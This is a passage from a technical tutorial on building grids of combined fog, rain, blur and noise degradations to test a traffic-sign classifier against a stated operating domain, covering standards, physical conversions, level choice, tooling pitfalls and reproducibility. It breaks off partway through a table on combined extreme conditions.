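ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sets out a format for describing the operating domain of automated road vehicles. It divides the domain into scenery (roads and junctions), environmental conditions (weather, airborne particles, illumination) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). Developers can include an attribute, exclude it or allow it only under some condition, and they must define the boundaries objectively.

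By that rule, "dusk" is too vague a limit for the example's domain. An instrument can check visibility, rainfall or speed, but two people can disagree about when dusk is over. The makers need to replace "dusk" with a light level in lux and add the missing turning rate. Suppose they choose a light level and a maximum turning rate of 15 degrees per second.

Aircraft engineers specify operating domains in much the same way. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes a domain as a list of parameters, each with a range of permitted values and sometimes with how often those values occur. Its example is a function for use during take-off, specified for speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach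 0.4 on take-off, so either the design excludes them or the specification has a gap that someone will discover in service. Too little training data is available from below sea level, so the machine-learning model has a narrower domain than the function it belongs to.

Kaakai and colleagues distinguish edge cases, where exactly one parameter is at an extreme, from corner cases, which lie where the domain's boundaries meet. The model has to work in both. In the running example, 100 m visibility on an otherwise fine day is an edge case, which becomes a corner case when combined with the heaviest rain, longest blur and poorest light. The full grid reaches the corners only if one level of each family lies exactly on the domain's limit.

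### From the system to the image

A classifier receives only pixels, so a domain stated in physical units has to be restated in terms of images. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) did this in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* for a program that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their system-level domain is a set of positions and angles, including distances of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the aiming point on the runway, angles of up to 4 degrees to either side, and a nose-down pitch of up to 8 degrees. They first defined the image-level domain as every image that a camera could record during a landing, which they admit is unusable.

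They refined it by calculating where the runway can appear in the frame, given the aircraft's position and the camera's focal length, and by listing the features that people rely on to recognise a runway. Weather would become a range of contrast and a range of brightness, with a distribution over each range that could differ between, say, Toulouse and Montreal. However, the tool that generated their images couldn't produce bad weather, so they narrowed the system's domain to clear daylight. (They have since added a flight simulator that can.)

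*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (Belcaid, Bonnafous et al., 2024) describes the operating domain of a drone detector at both system level and image level. At system level, the drones measure 0.5 to 1 m, the time is between 6 am and 10 pm, and the sky is sunny to slightly cloudy. At image level, the drones cover 20 to 400 square pixels, with 95% of them under 100, they are equally likely to appear anywhere in the frame, and the average brightness stays within a set range. Comparing the data with this list showed that 70% of the drones were in a small area at the centre of the image, so the team generated new images with the drones moved. The paper also reports that almost 95% of the boxes around the drones are smaller than 100 × 100 pixels, which is 10,000 square pixels, not the 100 given in the image-level description. One of the two figures presumably has the wrong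 units, and a similar error in a fog or blur setting would invalidate every dataset built from it.

Building the grid requires only the intensity ranges, because every combination gets its own dataset, however rare it is. Frequencies are useful for weighting the scores.

Both aviation projects follow drafts of ED-324/ARP6983, a standard for aeronautical systems that use machine learning. The European aviation standards body EUROCAE and the engineering association SAE International are still writing it, so a tester can use the method now but can't yet claim to comply with the standard. Belcaid and colleagues expected a public version in the second quarter of 2025. In August 2025, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft, and a committee presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target. EUROCAE's *Annual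 Report 2025* (2026) still lists the standard as under development, and the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The European regulator's own rules are also unsettled. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that the regulator is moving towards separate requirements for different areas of aviation.

### Converting the four ranges

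**Fog.** Visibility is the distance $V$ at which a dark object's contrast with the sky behind it falls to 5%. Contrast in fog shrinks as $e^{-\beta d}$, so

$$e^{-\beta V} = 0.05, \qquad \beta = \frac{\ln 20}{V} \approx \frac{3}{V}.$$

A visibility of 100 m corresponds to $\beta = 0.03$ per metre, the value used earlier. In that fog, a sign 20 m away keeps 55% of its contrast and one 40 m away keeps 30%. When visibility is 1,000 m, $\beta$ is 0.003 per metre and the same signs keep 94% and 89%.

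An older convention sets the threshold at 2%, which changes the formula to $\beta \approx 3.9/V$. A visibility of 100 m then means $\beta = 0.039$, and the sign at 40 m keeps only 21%. The dataset's makers therefore have to say which definition they used.

**Rain.** By the formula from Tremblay and colleagues, a sign at 40 m keeps 98% of its contrast at 2.5 mm per hour and 94% at 10, so the haze hardly changes over the range. For the streaks, the tester needs the number of drops. The Marshall–Palmer distribution, a standard formula in radar meteorology, gives the number of drops per cubic metre of air for each millimetre of diameter $D$:

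$$N(D) = 8000\, e^{-4.1\, R^{-0.21} D}.$$

Rain contains about 80 drops wider than 1 mm per cubic metre of air at 2.5 mm per hour, and about 250 at 10 mm per hour. Nearly all the visible streaks form within 4 m of the camera. Within that distance, the view of a 0.6 m sign 10 m away covers a thin pyramid of air with a volume of 0.077 cubic metres, which at any instant holds about six of these large drops at 2.5 mm per hour and 19 at 10 mm per hour. More drops cross the view while the shutter is open. The pyramid for a sign 40 m away has a sixteenth of the volume and holds about one large drop at 10 mm per hour and fewer than one at 2.5 mm per hour, so many of the distant signs would have no streak at the lower rate.

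**Motion blur.** A sign $X$ metres to the side of the camera's path and $d$ metres ahead appears $fX/d$ pixels from the centre of the image, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. If the car moves forward at speed $v$ during an exposure of $\tau$ seconds, the sign smears over roughly

$$L \approx \frac{f\,X\,v\,\tau}{d^2}$$

pixels. At 50 km/h, the car travels 0.14 m in 10 milliseconds. With the example's focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 3 m to the side smears by about 1 pixel at 20 m and 4 pixels at 10 m.

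The smear depends on exposure time and turning as well as speed. If the camera lengthens its exposure to 20 milliseconds at dusk, both smears double. A turn away from the sign adds the 5 pixels worked out earlier, whatever the distance. The worst case is then about 14 pixels for the sign at 10 m and 6 pixels for the sign at 40 m.

As with fog, the program can estimate each sign's distance from its width in pixels and set the blur to match. This estimate is unreliable for the largest images. A width of 250 pixels would put the sign 2.4 m ahead and 3 m to the side, outside most cameras' view, so the original camera must have had a different lens. The tester should shrink such images to a size that the example's camera could produce.

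**Noise.** The useful quantity is the signal-to-noise ratio, the signal divided by its random variation:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s + \sigma_r^2}}.$$

With the example's read noise of 3 electrons, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 50 for a signal of 2,500 electrons, between 9 and 10 for 100 electrons, and just under 6 for 40 electrons, the earlier figure for the white part of a sign at dusk. No formula will convert the makers' lux figure into electrons for an unfamiliar camera, so the simplest method is to photograph a sign at the darkest permitted light level and read the raw sensor values.

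### The lower limit

The meteorological threshold for fog, a visibility of 1,000 m, may be too mild for level 1. At that visibility, a sign 20 m away still has 94% of its contrast. If the classifier gives the same answers as it does on clean images, level 1 adds nothing to level 0, and 64 of the 256 datasets are redundant.

*CNS-Bench* has a good example of such a flat stretch. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image-generating model to produce pictures in which snow, rain, fog or an artistic style increases gradually, with a number called the scale controlling its strength. They trained a classifier on real photographs of ten kinds of object and tested it on the generated weather. Its accuracy stayed at around 95% up to a scale of 1.5 and began to fall at 2.0, with fog doing the most damage. Levels at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 would have told a tester almost nothing. (The scale isn't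 a physical unit, so nobody can look up which visibility corresponds to 2.0. That makes the method good for studying how accuracy declines but unsuitable for testing a stated limit.)

The tester can find the flat stretch by running each family alone at about twenty intensities and noting where accuracy first falls by a meaningful amount. A reasonable threshold here is half a percentage point, or 63 of the 12,630 images. If accuracy in the example first falls this much at a visibility of 400 m, where the sign at 40 m keeps 74% of its contrast, that visibility sets the lower limit for fog intensity.

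Fog that doesn't reduce accuracy by itself could still reduce it on a noisy image, so the tester should repeat the run with the other three families at moderate intensities. If accuracy starts to fall at a milder fog intensity in this second run, that intensity is the better lower limit. Checking the smallest signs separately is also useful, because average accuracy over all sizes can stay flat while accuracy on distant signs is already falling.

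### Testing past the upper limit

The upper limit for each family is the edge of the operating domain: 100 m visibility, 10 mm of rain per hour, the longest smear and 40 electrons. The tester should also build a few datasets somewhat beyond that edge.

One reason to test beyond the operating domain is that a system can encounter weather outside it. ISO distinguishes the operating domain, which is what a system is designed for, from the target operational domain, which is the conditions where people will use it. The target operational domain is often larger, so ISO calls for vehicles to have a fallback manoeuvre for leaving the operating domain and for tests outside it as well. A car that enters a fog bank will spend some time in visibility below 100 m before anything reacts. Kaakai and colleagues likewise allow a model's domain to be larger than the system's, to provide robustness.

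The limit is also imprecise. Simulated fog at 100 m may be easier to see through than real fog at 100 m, and the two definitions of visibility differ by about 30% in $\beta$. A classifier whose score drops from 95% at 100 m to 93% at 75 m would still perform well despite errors of that size, but one whose score drops to 60% would not. A test that stopped at the 100 m limit would give both classifiers the same result.

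For fog, a visibility of 75 m is a sensible choice because it gives $\beta = 0.04$, slightly more than the value for 100 m under the 2% definition, and so also covers confusion over which definition applies. The upper limit is the intensity at which people can no longer read the sign either.

Adding an intensity beyond the operating domain as a fifth level in every family would increase the grid from 256 datasets to 625. Five extra datasets provide most of what is needed. Four of them each take one family beyond its limit, and the fifth takes all four families beyond their limits together. Scores on these datasets show how much margin the classifier has beyond the domain, but a low score does not count as a failure inside it.

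### Degradation already in the source images

The conversions assume perfect source images, but real images already have some degradation. Fog is the easy case because the $\beta$ of the source image and the $\beta$ of the added fog add together. A daytime image taken in 10 km visibility has a $\beta$ of 0.0003, a hundredth of the value at the upper limit, so the tester can ignore it.

Blur and noise combine as the square root of the sum of squares. For two smears in the same direction,

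$$L_{\text{total}} \approx \sqrt{L_{\text{source}}^2 + L_{\text{added}}^2}.$$

Suppose an image already has 3 pixels of blur and the tester wants a total of 7. Adding 7 would give 7.6, so the correct amount to add is 6.3. Existing blur is a bigger problem at the mild end, where adding 1.5 pixels to the same image gives a total of 3.4, which is hard to tell from the original 3. The tester therefore adds slightly less blur at the upper limit and raises the lower limit until the added blur is noticeable.

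Estimating the typical blur for each image size and subtracting it keeps the test set intact. Discarding every blurred image from the clean set would be simpler because it avoids this calculation, but it would remove mostly nearby signs.

### How many levels, and how far apart

Once the mildest and most severe intensities are set, the tester has to choose any levels between them. Testing only the two limits can't show whether accuracy declines steadily or collapses at some point. A third level between them helps distinguish these cases. Beyond three levels, the grid grows quickly, so extra levels should go only to families that need them.

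Dünkel and colleagues record each image's failure point, the lowest scale at which the classifier gets it wrong, and plot how many images first fail at each scale. The failures are spread across scales under snow, but most occur at a scale of about 1.5 under a cartoon style. A transformation family with spread-out failures needs few levels, while one with clustered failures needs a level on each side of the drop in accuracy.

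Where to put the middle level depends on what the tester wants to keep equal. For fog between 400 m and 100 m, the three obvious rules give different answers:

| Equal steps in | Middle visibility | Contrast kept by a sign at 40 m (levels 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | 250 m | 74%, 62%, 30% |
| $\beta$ | 160 m | 74%, 47%, 30% |
| Contrast | 184 m | 74%, 52%, 30% |

Equal steps in visibility leave a large gap where fog becomes dangerous. Equal steps in $\beta$ are better here but can be too coarse in light fog. In the drone test by Levy Birkental and colleagues, most of the loss had occurred by the third of ten such levels. Equal steps in contrast come closest to equal visual change. For noise and blur, multiplying the intensity by a constant factor at each step has a similar effect, since increasing blur from 2 pixels to 4 changes the image much more than increasing it from 12 to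 14.

A fourth rule is to choose intensities that cause an equal loss of accuracy. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known example, the benchmark Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC). CCC tests methods that keep adjusting a network while it is in use, and it is designed to change the kind of degradation over time without making the images easier or harder to classify.

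CCC applies two of the 15 ImageNet-C families to each image, one after the other, with severities from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25. That makes 210 ordered pairs of families with 21 × 21 severity combinations each, or 92,610 settings. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 was recorded on 5,000 images at every setting, about 463 million degraded images in all. A sequence in CCC moves from one family to the next by lowering the first severity or raising the second by 0.25 at a time, whichever keeps the accuracy closer to a target. The targets are 34% for the easy version, 17% for the medium and 2% for the hard. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) still uses the benchmark.

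A tester could use the same kind of table to choose levels, say at the intensities where accuracy has fallen by 2, 5 and 10 points. This makes the levels of different families comparable, which no physical unit does. But the calibration is specific to one network. Press and colleagues ran nine networks on the medium version without any adjustment during use, and their accuracies ranged from 12% to 48%. The network that scored 48% fell to 16% on the hard version, behind three networks that it had beaten on the medium one. Press and colleagues also found that the accuracy of a different type of network, a vision transformer, was stable along the CCC sequences, so settings that are equally hard for one network may be about equally hard for another, although the drop in accuracy from one level to the next will differ.

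This rule causes a worse problem in safety testing. If the tester calibrates on the classifier under test and defines level 3 as a 10-point loss in accuracy, every classifier loses 10 points at level 3. A poor classifier would just reach that loss in lighter fog. Retraining the classifier would also move the levels, so the old and new results couldn't be compared. The mildest and most severe intensities must therefore come from the operating domain. Accuracy can help place the levels between them, preferably using two or three networks, after which the tester should record the levels and keep them fixed.

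In the running example, this leads to the following levels:

| Family | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog: visibility | 400 m | 180 m | 100 m |
| Rain: mm per hour | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Blur: pixels, sign at 10 m | 3.4 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Blur: pixels, sign at 40 m | 1.4 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| Noise: electrons from the sign's white | 400 | 125 | 40 |

The two rows for blur describe one family at two distances. The noise levels correspond to signal-to-noise ratios of about 20, 11 and 6.

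### Failures between the levels

A classifier that passes at 180 m and at 100 m will probably pass at 140 m, but the grid doesn't prove it. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) shows how badly this kind of inference can fail. They applied small shifts and rotations to each image, combining five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles between −30 and 30 degrees to make 775 versions.

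A ResNet-50 classified 76% of the original ImageNet images correctly, and 63% after one random shift and rotation. It classified 31% correctly under all 775 combinations of shift and rotation, compared with 45% under every rotation alone and 60% under every shift alone, so many images failed only when both were present.

The angles that caused errors didn't form one continuous block. The network could classify an image correctly at one angle, wrongly a few degrees further on and correctly again after that. For the same reason, Engstrom and colleagues had little success searching for the worst setting by following the gradient of the network's error. This method works well for finding harmful changes to individual pixels, but here it got stuck and left accuracy at 63%. Trying ten random settings per image and keeping the worst lowered accuracy to 48%. The 31 angles are 2 degrees apart, so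 there may be further failures between them.

Difficulty should increase more consistently with intensity for fog, blur and noise than for rotation. Rotating a sign by 10 degrees removes almost nothing from it, so there's no reason for 10 degrees to be harder than 8, whereas denser fog always leaves less to see. The score for a whole dataset also changes more smoothly than the result for one image, because different images fail at slightly different intensities. But a smooth average can still hide a serious failure, such as a stop sign misclassified at 140 m.

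The tester can use the existing twenty-intensity runs for the lower limit to check whether three levels are enough. For each pair of neighbouring levels, the tester counts the images that the classifier gets right at both levels but wrong somewhere in between. If there are only a handful, three levels are enough. If there are hundreds, the tester can add a level to that family, or build a few extra datasets in which each image gets its own random intensity between the two levels.

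## Enumerating every combination and counting the datasets

Once the tester has fixed the levels, a short program can build the whole grid by degrading a fresh copy of the clean test set for each combination.

```
levels    = {fog: [0,1,2,3], rain: [0,1,2,3], blur: [0,1,2,3], noise: [0,1,2,3]}
sequence  = [fog, blur, rain, noise]
base_seed = 41

for each combination s in the product of the four level lists:
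    for each image in the clean test set:
        x = the image as amounts of light, with decimals
        for each family in sequence:
            if s[family] > 0:
                seed = hash(base_seed, image name, family name)
                x = family(x, intensity of level s[family], distance to sign, seed)
        y = x converted back to an ordinary image file
        save y, or pass it to the classifier and save the answer
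    record s, the intensities, sequence, base_seed and software versions
```

The outer loop goes through every combination of the four levels, from (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) up to (3, 3, 3, 3), with the last level changing fastest. Python's `itertools.product` generates this list from the four level lists. The seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, and the same seed gives the same raindrops or noise every time.

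The program skips any family at level 0, so the first dataset should match the clean test set pixel for pixel. If it doesn't, there is an error in the conversion to light and back. In *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, RichardWebster and Veenhuis ran a similar check before testing an object detector in haze. They set the haze to zero, compared the detections with those on the original image, and got a score of exactly 1.0.

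### Writing the levels in NRTK

NRTK can generate a series of filters at increasing intensities from a start, a stop and a step. OpenTeams' *NRTK Tutorial* uses a start of 1, a stop of 10 and a step of 2 for the width of a blur, which gives widths of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 pixels. (Averaging over a width of 1 changes nothing, so these are really level 0 and four levels of blur.)

According to the reference page for NRTK's *PerturberStepFactory*, the range includes the start but not the stop. A tester who asks for rain from 2.5 to 10 mm per hour in steps of 2.5 gets 2.5, 5 and 7.5, and never tests 10, the limit of the operating domain. The step is the gap between values, although the tutorial describes it as the number of filters to generate, which contradicts the tutorial's own example. NRTK's *PerturberLinspaceFactory* takes the number of values instead of a step and includes the stop by default.

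Both functions space the values equally, but the visibilities in the running example (400, 180 and 100 m) are unevenly spaced. An explicit list of intensities for each family is safer and takes no longer to write.

Parameter values can also lose their decimals. The release notes for NRTK's *v0.27.0* describe a bug in a related function that converted values to whole numbers by default, turning an intensity of 0.5 into 0. The same conversion would have turned a fog coefficient of 0.03 per metre into 0, so every dataset meant to be foggy would have had no fog added.

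None of these functions combines every member of one family with every member of another. NRTK's *PerturberMultivariateFactory* produces every combination of several parameters, but the parameters must all belong to one filter, such as the number and size of drops on a lens. NRTK's *ComposePerturber* applies several different filters in a row but, according to its documentation, isn't expected to work with the functions that generate ranges. The tester therefore has to write an outer loop that builds a list of filters for each combination and applies them in turn.

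Some filters will also have to come from elsewhere. The 27 filters in NRTK *v1.0.0* include haze, drops on the lens and several kinds of noise, but not falling rain or blur along a straight line.

### Counting the datasets

The number of datasets is the product of the numbers of levels:

$$|S| = |S_1| \times |S_2| \times \dots \times |S_k|.$$

If each of the $k$ families has $m$ levels above 0, there are $(m+1)^k$ combinations. The running example has $m = 3$ and $k = 4$, which gives $4^4 = 256$.

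To count the combinations with exactly $a$ active families, choose which $a$ of the $k$ families are active and then one of $m$ levels for each:

$$N_a = \binom{k}{a}\, m^a.$$

| Active families | Choices of families | Choices of levels | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 54 |
| 3 | 4 | 27 | 108 |
| 4 | 1 | 81 | 81 |
| Total | | | 256 |

Almost three-quarters of the datasets have three or four families active. Testing one family at a time would cover only the 13 datasets in the top two rows.

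A fifth family with three levels raises the total to 1,024, and a sixth raises it to 4,096. One-at-a-time testing would cover 19 of those 4,096 combinations. Adding a fourth level of fog to the original four families multiplies the total by 5/4, from 256 to 320, whereas adding a new three-level family multiplies it by 4.

Testing fewer levels makes the grid much smaller:

| Levels in each family | 4 families | 5 families | 6 families |
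|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper limit only ($2^k$) | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Off and both limits ($3^k$) | 81 | 243 | 729 |
| Off and three levels ($4^k$) | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |

The smallest design never switches a family off, so every image has at least some fog, rain, blur and noise. It therefore leaves out the clean test set and can't be used to measure the effect of dense fog alone. The $3^k$ design includes the clean and fog-only datasets but lacks a middle level.

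### Storage and computing time

The classifier has to label every image in every dataset, so the running example requires 256 × 12,630 = 3,233,280 classifications.

Storing the images is easy if they are small. If the average sign image is 50 × 50 pixels with three bytes per pixel, it takes 7,500 bytes, and the whole grid takes 24 GB uncompressed, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The same number of full camera frames, at 1920 × 1080 pixels, would take about 20 TB.

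The alternative is to stream the images by degrading each one in memory, classifying it and discarding it. The tool that OpenTeams describes works this way and keeps only the scores. That is too little for a safety test, because someone will want to know which signs the classifier got wrong. Saving its answer for every image takes little space, since 3.2 million answers at 20 bytes each take 65 MB.

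For cropped signs, it makes sense to save the images too, so that anyone investigating a failure can open the exact picture. For full frames, the tester can save a small sample from each dataset for inspection and regenerate other images when needed, as long as the records are complete.

Computing time varies far more than storage. The small object detector that RichardWebster and Veenhuis used took about 62 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, including the steps before and after the network. At that speed, the 256 datasets in the running example would take 55 hours, and the 4,096 datasets from six families would take 37 days. A sign classifier does less work per image. If it handles 1,000 images per second on a graphics processor, those times fall to 54 minutes and 14 hours.

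Those figures leave out the time needed to degrade the images, which can be the larger part. Arif and colleagues ran 216 combinations on each of five tasks, and one task took 47.3 hours on a single graphics processor. Applying the degradations took between 0.09 and 76.7 times as long as running the model, depending on the task. Timing both steps on a few hundred images will show which is slower.

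If degrading the images is the slow step, reusing intermediate images helps. All four combinations with fog at level 2, blur at level 1 and no rain start with the same foggy, blurred image and differ only in the noise. A program that starts from the clean image for each combination applies 768 filters to every image, because each of the four families is active in 192 combinations. If it saves the intermediate images, it applies fog 3 times, blur 12 times, rain 48 times and noise 192 times. The total is 255 filters, one for each degraded dataset, which is about two-thirds fewer.

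To do this, the program has to finish all 256 versions of one image before starting the next, which swaps the two outer loops in the pseudocode. It then needs to hold only a few intermediate images in memory.

Testing takes much longer in simulated driving, because each test requires a simulated drive. In *PerturbationDrive*, Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2025) describe 2,450 test drives covering 49 transformations at five intensities on ten roads, with no transformations combined. They consider the full space of transformations, intensities and roads too large to test exhaustively, so they use a search algorithm to look for failures.

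### The sequence of the families

Suppose a program adds noise with a standard deviation of 20 brightness steps and then applies a Gaussian blur of 2 pixels, a soft blur whose weights follow a bell curve with that standard deviation. The blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, and the random ups and downs mostly cancel. If the noise in each pixel is independent, what remains is approximately

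$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}}{2\sqrt{\pi}\,\sigma_{\text{blur}}} = \frac{20}{2 \times 1.77 \times 2} \approx 2.8.$$

If the program blurs first and then adds the noise, the noise stays at 20. The two images use the same settings, but one is about seven times noisier.

Motion blur also averages noise away, though less strongly. A straight smear of $L$ pixels divides the noise by $\sqrt{L}$, so a 5-pixel smear reduces it from 20 to 8.9. Fog also reduces noise if it is applied afterward, because it shrinks all the differences between pixels, including the random ones.

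The next table shows the effect on a speed-limit sign whose digits differ from their background by 175 steps. It uses the 100 m fog from earlier, which leaves a sign at 40 m with 30% of its contrast.

| Sequence | Contrast | Noise | Contrast ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, then noise | 53 | 20 | 2.6 |
| Noise, then fog | 53 | 6 | 8.8 |
| 5-pixel smear, then noise | 70 | 20 | 3.5 |
| Noise, then 5-pixel smear | 70 | 8.9 | 7.8 |

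A sign with the same noise but no fog or blur has a ratio of 8.8. Adding the fog last therefore leaves the digits as distinct from the noise as they were in clear air, so the test omits the interaction between fog and noise. Both mistakes make the combination too easy, so an unsafe classifier could pass the test.

Fog and blur can go in either order on a flat sign. Fog multiplies every pixel by the same number and adds the same grey, so blur's averaging of nearby pixels gives the same result before or after it. In a street scene, where fog varies with distance, the order makes a small difference at the edges of objects.

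The tester can apply the transformations in the order they occur between the scene and the saved file. The earlier table of candidates follows this order, with fog first, then motion blur, then noise. Goyal and colleagues model low-light images this way, with each pixel collecting light from several points in the scene during the exposure and noise added to that mixture. *CURE* (2026), a paper on restoring damaged images, applies blur, then noise, then JPEG compression for the same reason.

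For less familiar families, *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) sorts degradations by whether they arise in the environment, the optics and sensor, the camera's processing and compression, or transmission. These categories were meant as a classification, but they also work as a sequence.

Rain should be added after the blur, even though it falls in the air, if the program pastes in finished streaks like the one by Tremblay and colleagues. These streaks already include the drop's movement during the exposure. Blurring the image afterwards would smear a streak two pixels wide across several more pixels and make it nearly invisible. In the running example, the program therefore applies fog, blur, rain and noise in that order, although the report still writes each combination as fog, rain, blur, noise. Fog comes before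 rain because nearly all the visible drops are within 4 m of the camera, in front of most of the fog.

Some test sets deliberately apply transformations in random order. *REALIS* (2026), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images, applies one to five transformations from a catalogue of 35 to each picture and records the exact sequence and strengths. Random order suits pictures that people crop, recompress and repost in any order, but it doesn't suit images from a car's camera, because light passes through fog before the sensor adds noise.

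Testing every sequence would also be expensive. A combination with $a$ active families has $a!$ possible sequences (2 for two families, 6 for three, 24 for four). Arif and colleagues work this out for three families with six levels each, counting level 0. If the sequence is fixed, there are 1 + 15 + 75 + 125 = 216 datasets, and if every sequence counts separately, there are

$$1 + 15 + 2 \times 75 + 6 \times 125 = 916.$$

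The running example would grow from 256 datasets to 2,713. Even with one intensity per family, six families can form 1,950 different chains of two or more. *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* tests 160 of them.

### Seeds and records

If a program draws new random numbers for the rain and noise in every dataset, the levels of each are hard to compare. A classifier might misclassify a sign in light rain because a streak crosses its digits, then classify it correctly in heavy rain because the streaks miss them.

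In a large test set, this barely affects the average. Suppose 600 of the 12,630 images are so borderline that, depending on the noise, the classifier is equally likely to be right or wrong. Its accuracy on two versions of the same dataset with different seeds would typically differ by only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, but about 300 images would be classified correctly in one version and incorrectly in the other. This makes any analysis of individual images unreliable. In the earlier check for failures between levels, with one intermediate intensity, about 75 of the 600 would come out right, wrong and right again by chance alone.

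Using the same seed for every image is no better, because all images of the same size would have streaks in the same places, and a pattern that misses the digits once would miss them every time. NRTK's random filters can cause this problem. According to the notes for *v0.27.0*, they have an option that restarts the random number sequence after every image. Without it, the sequence continues from one image to the next, so an image's noise depends on the order in which the images are processed.

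The pseudocode avoids both problems by computing the seed from the names of the image and the family, but not from the level. Each image has its own pattern, which stays the same in all 256 datasets while its strength changes. This takes some care inside the filters:

- The rain filter should place its drops in a fixed order and use the first few for light rain and more of the same list for heavy rain, so that light rain is a subset of heavy rain.
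- The noise filter should draw one number between 0 and 1 per pixel and look up the photon count at that rank in the Poisson distribution. A pixel that is unusually bright at 400 electrons is then unusually bright at 40 too. Restarting an ordinary Poisson generator with the same seed doesn't guarantee this.

A single set of random patterns could still skew the scores by chance. RichardWebster and Veenhuis used the same seed for 15 different numbers of drops on a lens and still got an uneven curve, because the positions of the drops mattered. They used only one image, so chance affected their results more than it would with thousands, but their advice to repeat the test with several seeds is sound. Rebuilding a handful of the 256 datasets with a new base seed is enough to show how much the scores change.

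The record for each dataset should allow someone else to rebuild it exactly. Leonhard and colleagues log the type, intensity and seed of every transformation, which lets them replay a drive that ended in a failure. The log should also include software versions, because defaults can change. Until version 0.27.0, NRTK's random filters defaulted to a seed of 1, and since then they have defaulted to a new seed on each run. After the upgrade, a script that didn't set a seed would have started producing a different dataset each time.

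Names and level numbers aren't enough to identify a transformation. Becker and colleagues compare two programs that both offer a "Gaussian blur" with levels from 1 to 5, but the same level can produce a different blur in each. The record should give the blur in pixels and identify the function that applied it.

They also measured how much each level changes an image, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which falls as the pixels change more. For most ImageNet-C-style families, the ratio fell steadily from level 1 to level 5. For elastic distortion, which warps the image, it was 14.4 decibels at level 1, 12.8 at level 2 and 18.7 at level 3, so level 3 changed the pixels less than level 1 did. Running the same measurement on all 256 datasets takes little effort. If a higher level changes the images less than a lower one, the tester should inspect some of them.

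File names are also worth checking. NRTK *v1.0.4* fixed an ordering bug in a dataset loader that could give images the wrong names. If names are mixed up, comparing images with the same name across two datasets means comparing two different signs.

### Errors in handling the images

**Resizing too early.** Most classifiers resize every image to a fixed size before labelling it. The safe rule is to apply every family at the camera's original resolution and leave the resizing to the classifier's own software, because resizing first changes how much of the sign a blur covers. Suppose the classifier in the example uses 48 × 48 pixels. At level 3, the blur on a sign 40 m away is 5.8 pixels, or 39% of the sign's 15-pixel width. If the program enlarges the image to 48 pixels before applying that blur, the blur covers only 12% of the sign. At 10 m, the image shrinks from 60 pixels to 48, so the 13.6-pixel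 blur covers 28% of the width instead of 23%. Noise should also be added before resizing, since shrinking an image averages away some of its noise.

A long blur mixes in pixels from beyond the edge of a tight crop, so if the full camera frame is available, the program should degrade the frame before cropping it. Because the German images are already cropped, the program has to fill in the missing pixels, usually by mirroring the edge. The result is least reliable for long blurs on images with narrow borders.

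**Rounding between steps.** An ordinary image file stores brightness in 8 bits, as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Repeated rounding does little harm to a bright image but can erase detail in a dark one. If a program dims an image to a fortieth of its brightness to imitate dusk and then rounds, brightnesses of 25 and 50 both become 1, and no later step can separate them. Keeping decimals until the last step avoids this.

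Clipping sets pixel values above 255 to 255 and values below 0 to 0. The dusk noise from earlier, with a standard deviation of 35 on a white background of 200, pushes about 6% of the background pixels above 255. Real cameras also clip, but only once, after the sensor has collected all the light. Library filters may each clip their own output, as NRTK's *SpeckleNoisePerturber* does by default. The program should clip and round once, after the last family, rather than between steps. It should save the result in a lossless format such as PNG, because JPEG compression would add an unintended degradation.

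Developers often want to train the next version of a classifier on degraded images. To do this, they have to split the original images into training and test sets before degrading them. If they instead pool all 256 versions of every image and randomly set aside a fifth for testing, practically every test image will have about 200 near-copies in the training data. The classifier can then score well by remembering the signs, so its score is a poor measure of how well it handles new ones. Splitting by image isn't enough for the German data, which has thirty images of each physical sign. All 7,680 clean and degraded versions of those thirty images have to be on the same side of the split.

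## Removing combinations that cannot occur or cannot be labelled

The program builds all 256 datasets, including two kinds that distort the results. The first kind combines conditions that never occur together where the vehicle drives. To identify these, the tester needs the camera's specifications, weather data and the makers' domain statement. The second kind combines conditions that do occur together, but the images are so degraded that nobody could read the sign, so the label no longer holds. Somebody has to look at the images to find these.

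### Limits that are too severe together

Testers often set intensity limits by eye for one family of transformations at a time, so every image they approve has only one degradation. In *Models of Computational Profiles*, for example, Merlo, Marhaba and colleagues (2021) picked a transformation, generated images at random intensities, looked at them, narrowed the range and repeated until they had two acceptable bounds.

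In the running example, the combination (3, 0, 3, 3) has the densest fog, the longest blur and the poorest light, but no rain. At 40 m, the sign is 15 pixels wide. If the vertical strokes of its digits are 1.5 pixels wide, a horizontal smear of 5.8 pixels leaves 1.5/5.8 = 26% of their contrast. The fog leaves 30%. The noise column gives the standard deviation on the white background.

| Active families, all at level 3 | Contrast | Noise | Contrast ÷ noise |
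|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 53 | none added | |
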